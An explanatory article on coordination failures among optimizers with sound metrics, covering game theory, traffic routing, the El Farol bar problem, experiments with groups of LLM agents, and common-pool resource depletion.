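# Coordination failure among many optimizers that each pursue a sound metric

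## What counts as a coordination failure when every metric is sound?

A coordination failure is a bad joint outcome that parties with at least partly compatible goals could have avoided. Traffic jams and overfished seas are familiar examples, and groups of AI agents now produce new ones. In many of these cases, nobody makes an obvious mistake. Each person, firm or machine pursues a reasonable measure of its own success, but the combined result is bad for all of them.

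A small case occurred in San Francisco on Saturday, December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025) and traffic signals went dark across major corridors. Waymo, which operates hundreds of driverless taxis in the city, has its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car may also request a confirmation check before it crosses. This is sensible for one car at one dead signal, and the practice had worked in smaller outages. But the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and the requests spiked. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a backlog formed, and in some cases the late responses added to congestion on already crowded streets. A comment from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school pointed to images of robotaxis blocking one another, which may be hard to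 undo under a system that treats each vehicle as independent. Waymo blames the outage itself for most of the gridlock, so the confirmation requests may have played only a modest part.

### Metrics, goals and Goodhart's law

An optimizer is anything that chooses actions to raise a score, called its metric. Commuters, firms and AI agents are all examples. The goal is whatever the metric is supposed to stand for. If a school's metric is its exam results, for example, the goal is its pupils' learning.

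A metric can diverge from its goal, which is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four forms, three of which need only one optimizer. Wind power illustrates these three. In the regressional form, a developer picks the windiest of many measured sites, partly because measurement error inflated its reading. In the extremal form, the developer extrapolates the relation between height and wind speed past the atmospheric boundary layer, where it no longer holds. In the causal form, the developer builds so many windmills in an area that they change the wind and break the relation the developer relied on. In the adversarial form, the actions of another party with different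 goals cause the collapse.

The stalled robotaxis were following a rule that worked in small outages but broke down in a large one, as in the extremal form. The rule left the range where it worked largely because the other cars were following it too. Taken alone, the rule was sound. To define soundness, let *a* be one optimizer's action, *b* everyone else's actions, and G(*a*, *b*) that optimizer's goal. Its metric is sound if, with *b* fixed, the actions that score higher also serve G better. Soundness guarantees nothing when *b* changes, and in a group of optimizers *b* does change, because the others are raising their scores as well. Even a metric identical to the goal gives no protection, since G depends partly on the others' choices.

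Several recent works apply this point to AI. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a system can be perfectly aligned with its specification and still take part in harmful collective dynamics. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) argues that interacting agents can develop strong collective biases even when each agent is unbiased. The logic is hard to fault, but the experimental support is weaker than it looks. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), which also defends this thesis, concedes that the studies it cites use different notions of alignment and that none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted.

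*AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) shows why that concession is important. It concludes that alignment "does not compose by default" when many agents form an organization. But in one mechanism it describes, a manager agent splits a task into pieces, and any constraint missing from the written sub-task tends to be lost. A sub-agent with such a brief has a bad metric from the start. A better brief would do much to solve this serious problem, but it can't help when the metrics are already sound.

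### Manheim's five failure modes

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) is the fullest attempt to extend Goodhart's law to several optimizers. Manheim studies agents that can do well in some circumstances but hurt their own outcomes because of what other agents do. He assumes that they optimize without explicit coordination or prior knowledge of one another, and sorts the resulting failures into five modes.

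| Failure mode | What happens | One of Manheim's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental steering | Several agents together change the system in a way that at least one did not anticipate | Fishing fleets in separate regions jointly cause a collapse |
| Coordination failure | Agents clash although their goals are potentially compatible | Scientists spend effort competing for grants |
| Adversarial optimization | An opponent exploits gaps in a victim's model | Traders move a price to dupe others into buying |
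| Input spoofing and filtering | An opponent plants false evidence or hides true evidence | False reviews distort a rating system |
| Goal co-option | An opponent takes control of the system that the victim runs or relies on | An attacker alters stored training labels |

In one toy model of coordination failure, "unintended resource contention", agents divide a fixed resource. Each agent has a limited budget. It first bids for a share, and receives a fraction of the resource equal to its bid divided by the total of all bids. It then spends the rest of its budget on using the resource. The agents have different aims, but each benefits from the agents' total use of the resource. Use can therefore be positive-sum, but bidding is zero-sum, so if every agent doubles its bid, the shares stay the same and everyone has less left to spend on use. Manheim gives the example of research funding, where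 spending in every field may benefit everyone, but researchers with different priorities compete for one pool. The effort they put into winning grants takes away from their research, sometimes enough to cause a net loss.

"Unnecessary resource contention" repeats the contest but gives all the agents the same reward function. Without coordination, they still overspend on bids, so differing aims can't explain the waste. The model probably relies on the assumption that the agents know nothing about each other. An agent would have little reason to outbid its rivals if it knew they would use the resource in the same way and just as well.

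Comparing coordination failure with the other modes helps show where it ends. A badly chosen metric can fail with only one optimizer. In an example from Manheim and Garrabrant, a teacher raises test scores by changing the marks, so the scores no longer track learning. Deliberate exploitation requires a second party, who gains from the victim's loss. The electricity grids that Enron manipulated set prices by a known optimization procedure, so an owner of power lines or plants could schedule maintenance to shift those prices in its own favour. Manheim notes that this was legal. Enron got the result it wanted, whereas in a coordination failure every party would prefer some other achievable outcome.

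Accidental steering is harder to distinguish from coordination failure. In Manheim's threshold model, each agent raises a variable that only it can see. The shared goal rises with the total up to a limit and then turns sharply negative. Suppose five agents face a limit of 10 and each contributes 2, which puts the goal at its maximum of 10. If one agent goes up to 3, its own metric improves but the goal drops to minus 11. The agent's metric is no longer sound at the limit, because raising it harms the agent's own goal even if the other four change nothing. Showing the agents the running total would fix this, at least among agents that share the goal. In a true coordination failure, the optimizers can know everything about the situation and still reach a bad outcome.

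Manheim does not keep to this distinction himself. His first example of the threshold model is overfishing, which he classes as accidental steering and, in the same sentence, calls a "type of coordination failure", adding that the fishing groups are usually selfish, which makes matters worse. The example can be read as covering two cases: a fleet that crosses the threshold unknowingly is an instance of steering, while one that foresees the collapse but keeps fishing, because restraint by one boat would not prevent it, is in a coordination failure. He also links the threshold model to the story of two price-setting bots on Amazon that raised the price of a biology book to tens of millions of dollars, which was a runaway feedback loop with no obvious threshold.

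The models are also incomplete in other ways. Manheim doesn't specify the utility function or solve for an equilibrium, so he shows that waste can occur but leaves its size to the economics of contests. He bases his remark that coordination "can in general be considered impossible" on a 1973 theorem by Allan Gibbard, which proves that practically every non-dictatorial voting scheme with three or more possible outcomes sometimes gives a voter a reason to misreport their preferences. The theorem identifies a real obstacle to designing rules, but it doesn't show that coordination is impossible in general, since people coordinate every day on which side of the road to drive.

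Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, find over-optimization a useful way to understand some multi-agent risks but too narrow for others, so they classify failures by the agents' objectives instead. In "miscoordination", agents share an objective but fail to achieve it jointly. In "conflict", which includes depleted commons as well as wars, agents with different but overlapping objectives miss an outcome that would be better for some of them and worse for none. Manheim's contest with identical rewards is a case of miscoordination, and his contest with different aims is a case of conflict. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but greater capability may make conflict worse.

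### Two small games

Game theory makes the distinction exact, and two games with two players and two choices each are enough to show it. The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both stayed silent. Staying silent is "cooperating" with the other suspect and confessing is "defecting". With the payoffs that Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, uses (higher is better, and the row player's payoff comes first), the game looks like this:

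| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Defecting earns 4 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 2 instead of 1 against a defector. So both players defect and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no optimizer can gain by changing only its own choice. The failure comes from an externality, an effect of one optimizer's action on others that its own metric leaves out. In this table, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting always gains 1 and lowers the other player's score by 2, but the switching player's metric doesn't count that loss.

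The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that this result can occur without selfishness. If the payoffs stand for any goals at all, the members of a group who each pursue their goals rationally may all achieve less than if they had not. Two charities with different causes could be in this position if each bids up the price of the same advertising slots.

The stag hunt has a different structure. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A stag takes both of them, and a hunter can catch a hare alone. Skyrms gives these payoffs:

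| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This game has two equilibria in which each hunter makes a definite choice. Both hunt stag or both hunt hare, since each does best by matching the other. The question of which one a group ends up in is called the problem of equilibrium selection. The hunters' interests don't conflict, since both do better in the stag equilibrium, but they can still get stuck in the hare one. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt either animal expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and so hunts hare. With these numbers, stag is the better choice only for a hunter who is more than three-quarters sure that the other will hunt stag too.

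Hammond and colleagues tested such incompatible conventions with a driving example. They trained one copy of a language model on American rules, under which drivers pull right for an emergency vehicle, and another copy on Indian rules, under which they pull left. Either convention works if everyone follows it. Together, the two specialized models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The test was small and the models are now old, but it isolates the coordination failure well because each model had learned a good rule.

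Economists and computer scientists compare such games by measuring how far an equilibrium falls short of the best possible outcome. *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007) defines the price of anarchy as the ratio of the worst equilibrium's value to that of the optimum, and the price of stability as the same ratio for the best equilibrium. If value means the sum of the two payoffs, a ratio of 1 is perfect and lower is worse. (With costs in place of payoffs, higher is worse.) The prisoner's dilemma above has one equilibrium, worth 4 against a possible 6, so both ratios are two-thirds. In the stag hunt, the worst equilibrium is worth 6 against a possible 8, so the price of anarchy is three-quarters, but the price of stability is 1. A gap between the two ratios means that the players could move from the worst equilibrium to a better one without any change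 to their payoffs.

Many economists reserve "coordination failure" for games like the stag hunt. Cooper and John (1988), in *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models*, apply it to an economy stuck in a low-activity equilibrium when a better one exists, where no single agent has an incentive to move first. The prisoner's dilemma does not qualify under this usage because it has no better equilibrium. Manheim's wording covers both games, and this wider sense suits a question about metrics because in both games the players' scores are sound and the players do worse than they could have.

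Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms supposes that the game has a 60 percent chance of continuing after each round, and that players choose between always defecting and cooperating until the other defects. Two conditional cooperators then expect 7.5 each in total. Someone who always defects against a conditional cooperator expects 7, and the cooperator 4, while two constant defectors expect 5 each. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are now both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. This change does not occur if the chance of another round is below 50 percent. Repetition can therefore remove the incentive to defect against a conditional cooperator, but the players still have to trust each other to cooperate.

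### Three causes

The one-shot prisoner's dilemma arises because each player's metric omits the player's effect on the other. *Institutional AI* (2026) states the general form for AI agents. Individual players can still gain by deviating from the outcome with the highest total payoff, so that outcome cannot be an equilibrium. If this is the cause, the obvious repair is to add the missing effect to the metric. A player whose score subtracted the other's loss would count defection as a gain of 1 minus a loss of 2, or −1, and would cooperate.

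That repair does not help two hunters who are both hunting hare. If one of them switches to stag alone, its own payoff falls from 3 to 0 and the other's stays at 3. The switch has no uncounted benefit, and a metric that summed both payoffs would also fall, from 6 to 3. Each hunter needs a reason to expect the other to switch at the same time. Cooper and John use "spillovers" for the effects of one player's action on another's payoff. They use "strategic complementarity" for cases where more of an action by one player makes more of it the best choice for the other, and in their model several symmetric equilibria can arise only in such cases. Having several possible equilibria is therefore a separate cause of failure from omitted effects, although one situation can contain both. The formula in *Institutional AI* describes only omitted effects, because in the stag hunt the best outcome is already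 an equilibrium.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), in its review of earlier research, lists incentives, information and the lack of coordination mechanisms as the reasons agents miss a better feasible outcome. Optimizers may also miss it because they reason too much alike. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a game with as many identical machines as jobs, in which each job seeks the least crowded machine. In every equilibrium where each job settles on one machine, no two jobs share a machine, which is optimal. But if all the jobs have the same program, the same information and no way to break ties at random, they all pick the same machine. Each would gain by leaving, so this outcome is not an equilibrium, but if they all leave by the same rule, they end up together on another machine.

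AI makes this cause more pressing because a few underlying models may come to power many agents. Hammond and colleagues therefore warn of correlated failures, and recommend diversity among agents and monitoring for correlated behaviour. They also report an argument that similarity can help agents cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy of itself, an agent might cooperate because it reasons that the copy will probably make the same choice. Decision theorists disagree about this reasoning, but it shows that similarity is harmful mainly where the optimizers need to make different choices.

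Two of the three causes were present at once in the San Francisco case. Each request for confirmation could lengthen the wait of other cars, an effect that the requesting car's own decision didn't account for, and cars with the same driving software responded to the same dark signals in the same way. Waymo's main technical remedy was a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. Waymo owned every car in the queue and could change them all together, which rival firms or strangers on a road cannot do.

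## Why do correct individual choices produce congestion?

Independent drivers choose their routes mostly to shorten their own trips. Travel time is a sound metric for that purpose, but congestion can arise in two ways when everyone minimizes it. First, each driver's travel time excludes the delay they cause others, so traffic can be slow even if nobody makes a mistake. Second, drivers who reason alike from the same information can crowd onto one road while a better one is nearly empty.

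### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the simplest example in 1920. Two roads join the same two towns. The wide road takes an hour however many people use it. The narrow road is shorter but fills up. It takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it, so 15 minutes with a quarter of them and an hour with all of them.

The narrow road never takes longer than the wide one, so a driver loses no time by choosing it. If every driver chooses it, they all take an hour. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a driver who switched to the wide road would still take an hour.

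A planner could shorten the average trip by dividing drivers between the two roads. If a share *x* takes the narrow road, the average trip takes *x* × *x* + (1 − *x*) × 1 hours, which is lowest at *x* = 1/2, where it is 3/4 of an hour. Half the drivers then take 30 minutes and the other half still take an hour, so no one is worse off. The price of anarchy is the average travel time when drivers choose for themselves divided by the lowest possible average, which here is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

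The gap arises because each driver's metric omits the delay they cause others. In this example, a driver who joins the narrow road spends *x* hours on it and delays the drivers already there by another *x* hours in total. The trip therefore adds 2*x* hours to everyone's combined travel time, but the driver's metric includes only half of that. Drivers who compare *x* with 1 keep choosing the narrow road until it is full. Drivers who compared 2*x* with 1 would stop at the optimum, *x* = 1/2. A toll equivalent to the omitted delay would correct the comparison, and New York's road charge is based on the same idea.

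The inefficiency depends on the amount of traffic. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) calculates the ratio of equilibrium to optimal total travel time on Pigou's roads as traffic grows. With half the original traffic or less, the equilibrium is optimal because total travel time is lowest when everyone takes the narrow road. The ratio peaks at 4/3 with the original traffic, then falls back towards 1. With twice the traffic it is 8/7, because many drivers use the wide road in both the equilibrium and the optimum.

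Roughgarden and Tardos proved that 4/3 is also the worst possible ratio for any road network in which the delay on each road rises in a straight line with its traffic. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019) notes that two parallel roads are enough to reach this bound. If delays rise more steeply, the ratio can be much higher. Real cities may do better. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) cites an estimate for Singapore of between 1.11 and 1.22, which is an upper bound on the city's true price of anarchy.

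### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that the same missing term can make a new road harmful. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2002) gives an example with six travellers and two routes. Each route has two roads. One congests quickly, delaying each traveller by 10 times the number of travellers on it, and the other delays each traveller by 50 plus the number on it. The upper route starts with its quickly congesting road, and the lower route ends with its own. If three travellers take each route, each traveller's total delay is 30 + 53 = 83.

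Now a link opens between the midpoints of the two routes, at a cost of 10 plus 1 for every traveller on it. It lets a traveller use both of the quick-to-congest roads and skip both of the expensive ones. For someone alone in the network, this is a great improvement, from 61 to 31. With six travellers, the costs develop as follows:

| | Upper route | Route over the link | Lower route | Total cost |
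|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the link opens** | 3 pay 83 each | – | 3 pay 83 each | 498 |
| **One traveller switches** | 2 pay 82 each | 1 pays 81 | 3 pay 93 each | 524 |
| **A second traveller switches** | 2 pay 92 each | 2 pay 92 each | 2 pay 92 each | 552 |

The first traveller to switch leaves the upper route and saves 2. The switch adds 10 to each of the three trips on the lower route and takes 1 off each of the two still on the upper route, a net loss of 28 for the others. The switcher's own metric includes none of this. One of the lower travellers, now at 93, can then get down to 92 by switching too. After that, nobody can gain by moving. Anyone who gave up the link would be at 93, so all six are stuck at 92, up from 83 before the link existed.

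Wolpert and Tumer also write out the missing term for two sources that send packets through a shared router. Let *x* and *y* be the numbers of packets from the two sources, and let V(*x* + *y*) be the delay of each packet at the router. The first source tries to reduce *x* × V(*x* + *y*), the total delay of its own packets. It leaves out *y* × V(*x* + *y*), the total delay of the other source's packets, which also depends on *x*.

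In a 2009 laboratory experiment, 18 participants chose routes for 40 rounds in a network of this kind, where the equilibrium cost was 300 each without the link and 360 with it. On average, 14.8 of them still took the link. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, repeated the experiment with 18 agents running GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and varied how they described past rounds to the agents. When the agents saw a summary of everyone's choices and their own payoffs, an average of 10.9 took the link. When the summary instead showed how much they would have gained from their best alternative, 17.4 did. Clearer feedback about their own interests moved the agents closer to the worse outcome because, in this network, better optimization of the same metric makes the problem worse.

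### The El Farol bar

Drivers in these networks could know exactly what everyone else was doing and still make the same choices. Another kind of congestion arises when people have to guess what others will do. The economist W. Brian Arthur described it in 1994 using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In his version, which *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) restates, a fixed group of people each decide every week whether to go. They can't consult one another and know only past attendance. The bar is enjoyable if attendance stays below a threshold and unpleasant if it is overcrowded.

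When people go to a bar only if they expect it to be quiet, no forecast that they all share can be right. If everyone predicts a quiet evening, they all go and the bar is packed, and if everyone predicts a crowd, they all stay home and it is empty. The forecast may have been a sensible reading of past attendance, but it fails because everyone acts on it. The group does well only if its members respond differently to the same attendance record.

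Chance is one source of such differences. Suppose there are 100 people and room for 60, and each person goes with a probability of 0.6, independently of the rest. Attendance then averages 60, with a standard deviation of about 5. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, give a formula for what happens when the choices are correlated. For N people who each go with probability *p*, and a correlation of ρ between any two people's choices, the variance of attendance is

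N*p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ].

A correlation of 0.1 between people's choices raises the standard deviation of the number who go in the example from 5 to 16. With a correlation of 1, either everyone goes or nobody does. Each person still goes 60 percent of the time, so testing one person alone would show nothing unusual.

### A warning that filled the wrong road

Agents that run on the same AI model are likely to make correlated choices. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) studied this with 50 agents running GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each day, every agent chose between two identical roads. A road with *n* of the N agents on it took 20 + 80*n*/N minutes, so every trip took 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 if they all used one road. The agents knew the rules and their own last five trips, and were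 instructed to consider how others might react to the same information.

The researchers varied only the daily traffic broadcast. They ran each of four versions ten times for 60 rounds, with these median results:

| Broadcast | Average trip | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost all changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 minutes | Many changed roads, with smaller swings |
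| A tip naming the road that was less crowded yesterday | 64 minutes | Stayed close to an even split |
| The same tip plus a warning | 95 minutes | About 96 percent used the same road |

Without a broadcast, the agents on the slower road tended to leave it together. In one run, a split of 21 to 29 became 29 to 21 and then 2 to 48, and large groups kept switching back and forth. Choosing by coin flip would have given an average of 60.8 minutes.

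The warning was a single sentence saying that many drivers would probably see the tip and switch, so the recommended road might become congested. Nearly all the agents then avoided that road. It stayed almost empty, so the next day's broadcast recommended it again, with the same warning and the same result. In one run examined closely, 89 percent of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its choices, but they fit its behaviour. None of the ten runs escaped this pattern when the researchers extended them to 100 rounds.

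A typical split was 47 to 3. Each of the 47 took 95.2 minutes, and any one of them could have cut that to 26.4 by switching alone. The crowded state was therefore not a Nash equilibrium, unlike Pigou's case, where no driver on the narrow road could save time by leaving. On these two roads, the even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum, so agents that competently minimized their own travel time would have lost almost nothing. These agents pursued a sound metric badly, and charging them for the delay they caused would only have strengthened a reason to switch that they already had and did not act on.

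This limits what the experiment can show about sound metrics. It is better evidence that testing one agent at a time can miss a failure of the group. Avoiding the recommended road is sensible for an agent whose neighbours take it, and is harmful only when nearly all the agents avoid it. In groups of 20 agents, the average trip took 71 minutes when nobody was warned, 95 when everyone was, and 65 when five were warned and the rest received yesterday's travel times. About 70 percent of the agents that saw travel times chose the less crowded road, but only about 4 percent of those that saw the warning did, so mixing the two kinds of agent split them almost evenly between the roads.

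Better feedback only partly helped. Adding the previous day's travel times to the warning cut the average from 95 to 86 minutes. When travel times replaced the warning on day 31, almost everyone took the empty road, and the jam moved there. Over the following days the swings became smaller, and the average fell to between 67 and 74 minutes.

The effect was weaker in other model families. The warning added about 3 minutes to the average trip with Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and no run with either model met the researchers' criterion for being locked onto one road. When the original GPT model reasoned before answering, trips under the warning averaged 70 to 75 minutes, compared with 91.5 without reasoning, and again no run locked. But reasoning did not prevent locking in GPT-6 Luna, a newer model. At its default reasoning setting, it locked onto one road in all ten runs,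 including the five in which it received the tip without the warning. Every agent received an instruction to consider other drivers' reactions, which may have encouraged this second-guessing.

### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play the game in twelve groups of 20, with a small bonus for shorter trips. The groups averaged 62.0 minutes with yesterday's travel times and 61.8 minutes with the tip and warning. GPT groups of the same size averaged 73 and 96 minutes, respectively.

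Under the warning, people followed the tip 51 percent of the time on average, but their individual habits were stable and different, with some usually following it and others usually avoiding it. Among 100 GPT agents, 98 followed it less than a tenth of the time. The variety among people is a plausible reason why the human groups stayed balanced, although the experiment doesn't isolate it from other differences, such as the bonus.

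Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT agents in 24 groups, all of which received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI-controlled but not how many. Average trips, in minutes, were:

| Agents among the 20 players | Everyone | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 57.2 | 66.5 |
| 15 | 71.0 | 43.5 | 80.2 |

The people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents, the people chose it 91 percent of the time. This helped the group as a whole, since an all-agent group averaged 96 minutes, but five people could not offset 15 agents crowding onto the same road. The overall average also hides unequal trip times. With 15 agents, the people's trips were much shorter than the 60 minutes of an even split, while the agents' trips were 20 minutes longer. If real agents travelled or bought capacity for clients,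 those clients could bear the effects of the congestion, a possibility the study raises but did not test.

### Better information and the same response

The warning was a forecast that turned out to be false, but a follow-up experiment suggests that accurate information would not solve the problem. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave agents a true report that a failed server was working again. In the final round, nine agents each had one job left. The recovered server could process six jobs and a second server could process two, so the servers could have finished eight of the nine jobs.

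In each of 24 trials where the agents were also told how recovery worked, all nine agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 chose the recovered server. It completed six jobs per trial while the other server was idle. This was not an equilibrium, because any one agent could have raised its chance of success from two in three to certainty by switching to the idle server. All five models in the study left some capacity unused. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, giving each agent a different number spread out the requests and increased the number of completed jobs, even without instructions for using the numbers. The agents needed something to tell them apart more than they needed further facts about the servers.

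Seeing one another's choices can also make congestion worse. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten identical agents play six games and varied how many of the others' past choices each agent could see. In the El Farol game, the group's total payoff tended to fall as the agents saw more. They tended to avoid what they had seen others do, and the more they saw the same choices, the more they avoided them together. In games where agents gain by matching or by learning from one another, seeing more helped or made little difference. All the agents used one small open model, so the pattern may not hold for stronger models.

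### Scarce capacity and more elaborate agents

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tests whether more elaborate agents cope better with a scarce resource. Seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a resource that has room for between one and six of them. They run on six very small language models, one of which is used twice, with 124 to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each model is given the number of agents that used the resource in recent rounds and predicts the next number. Separate code converts this prediction into a probability that there will be room, adjusts it for the agent's disposition, which ranges from following the model's forecast to opposing it, and then draws the agent's choice at random. An agent gains a point for using the resource when there is room or holding back when there isn't, and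 otherwise loses a point.

Johnson compares five versions. In the simplest, agents have no working language model and flip weighted coins. The other four use identical models with adapting dispositions, different models with fixed dispositions, different models with adapting dispositions, and different models that adapt and also form groups with similar agents. When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, the coin flips caused the fewest overloads and the identical adapting models the most. When there was room for more than half, the two most elaborate versions almost never overloaded the resource. The overload rates crossed when capacity was about half the population, and the crossover between the two most elaborate versions also appeared with 11 and 15 agents.

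According to Johnson, the group-forming agents usually split into two opposing blocs of three and one agent on its own. A bloc of three overloads a resource with room for two but fits easily when there is room for four. This clearly illustrates how correlated choices interact with scarcity, but it doesn't establish that intelligence is harmful. The simplest agents flipped coins weighted to match capacity divided by population, so they started with the most useful piece of information, which the other agents did not know. Counting overloads also misses wasted capacity. When there was room for five or six, only three or four of the group-forming agents used the resource on average, so they avoided overloads partly by leaving capacity unused.

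The result that some individuals "profit handsomely" while the system fails also needs careful interpretation, because an agent can win a round without getting any of the resource. With room for only one agent, the group-forming agents disposed to follow their forecasts won 84 percent of rounds, although the resource was overloaded in about 92 percent. The winners of an overloaded round are the agents that stay away, so most of these wins must have brought the agent none of the resource.

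Johnson argues that models of this size are realistic for devices that must work without an internet connection. They reveal little about agents that can reason about one another. For those, he points to experiments he and Mori ran with larger models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When four agents shared a resource with room for two, the larger models overloaded it in 72.5 percent of rounds and smaller commercial models in 53.8 percent. Independent coin flips would have overloaded it in 31.25 percent.

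The comparison with coin flips is more convincing than the comparison between large and small models. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that their runs also differed in the personalities they assigned to the agents and in how they added randomness, so model size may not explain the gap. Personality alone had a large effect. With three agents and room for one, a group told to be cautious overloaded the resource in 25 percent of rounds, while a group told to be optimistic did so in 89 percent. The groups also had only three or four members, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

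The scoring may also account for some of the overloads. The agents were told to earn as many points as possible, and they could also earn a point by holding back. With three agents and room for one, Mori and Johnson calculate that a shared random rule earns the most points if each agent goes half the time, which overloads the resource in 50 percent of rounds. If each went a third of the time, average demand would match capacity and overloads would fall to 26 percent, but the agents would earn fewer points.

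## Why do users deplete a resource they all depend on?

Fisheries, pastures and aquifers are common-pool resources, which means that many users can draw on them and each withdrawal leaves less for the rest. Users tend to take too much for the same reason that drivers fill Pigou's narrow road. But a congested road clears when traffic thins out, while a fishery that boats have emptied may take years to recover. Today's withdrawals therefore also affect what the same users can take later, which gives even a selfish user a reason to hold back.

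### Gordon and Hardin

Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, attributed most of the problems called depletion or overexploitation to the fact that the sea's resources yield no economic rent, the income left after fishers have covered their costs. As long as some rent remains, more boats join, and each new boat makes fish scarcer for the others, until no rent is left. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, a history of Gordon's model, reports his conclusion that fishers would maximize the rent by focusing on profit instead of the size of the catch. But this works only for the profit of the fishery as a whole, because a boat that maximizes its own profit ignores how much its catch reduces the other boats' profits.

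The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the argument famous. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) imagines a pasture open to all and a herdsman deciding whether to add an animal. The herdsman keeps all the proceeds from selling it, which Hardin counts as a gain of nearly 1, but bears only a fraction of the loss from overgrazing, because the damage falls on every herdsman. Every herdsman makes the same calculation, so they all keep adding animals. The idea was older than his paper. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that Hardin credited lectures from the 1830s by William Forster Lloyd but did not mention Gordon.

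Hardin also observed that whether an act is harmful depends on the state of the system. A plainsman who killed a bison for its tongue wasted little when the herds were vast, but the same act would be appalling with a few thousand animals left. A sound metric can likewise fail when the state of the system changes. Hardin doubted that appeals to conscience would help, since voluntary taxes would favour people who lack a conscience. He recommended private property where fencing is possible, and otherwise taxes or laws, which he summed up as "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". In a later essay, Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, his claim was about an "unmanaged" commons, which is compatible with Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities can sustain shared resources under their own rules.

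### How much overuse to expect

A small model puts numbers on the argument. Suppose that *n* users each choose a harvest *x*ᵢ, and that *X* is the total. Each unit is worth *a* − *X*, where *a* is a constant, so a unit is worth less the more everyone takes. User *i* earns

*x*ᵢ(*a* − *X*).

Taking slightly more earns the user *a* − *X* per extra unit but lowers the value of the *x*ᵢ units the user already takes. These effects balance when *x*ᵢ = *a* − *X*. The same condition holds for every user, so they all take the same amount and *X* = *nx*ᵢ. Solving for *x*ᵢ shows that each user harvests *a*/(*n* + 1).

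Every user then earns *a*²/(*n* + 1)², and the group earns *n* times that. A single owner of the whole resource would choose *X* to maximize *X*(*a* − *X*), which means taking *a*/2 and earning *a*²/4. Dividing the first total by the second gives the group's share of the best possible result:

4*n*/(*n* + 1)².

The share is 89 percent for two users, 64 percent for four and 33 percent for ten.

With four users and *a* = 20, for example, the best total is 100, which the group reaches if each user takes 2.5 units. A user who takes one more unit gains 6.5, while the other three lose 2.5 each, or 7.5 altogether. In equilibrium each user takes 4 units and the total falls to 64, because each ignores the loss to the others, as drivers do on Pigou's roads.

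As the number of users grows, the value of a unit approaches zero, which is Gordon's vanishing rent. Hardin went further, writing that herdsmen must increase their herds "without limit". In the model, however, herdsmen stop adding animals at a definite point because each bears part of the damage. They still overuse the resource, which can be very wasteful without destroying it.

### When the resource grows back

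The model covers a single period, so what a user takes today does not affect the supply tomorrow. If the resource regenerates, today's harvest does affect later supply, and a user who leaves some of the resource may be able to harvest the regrowth.

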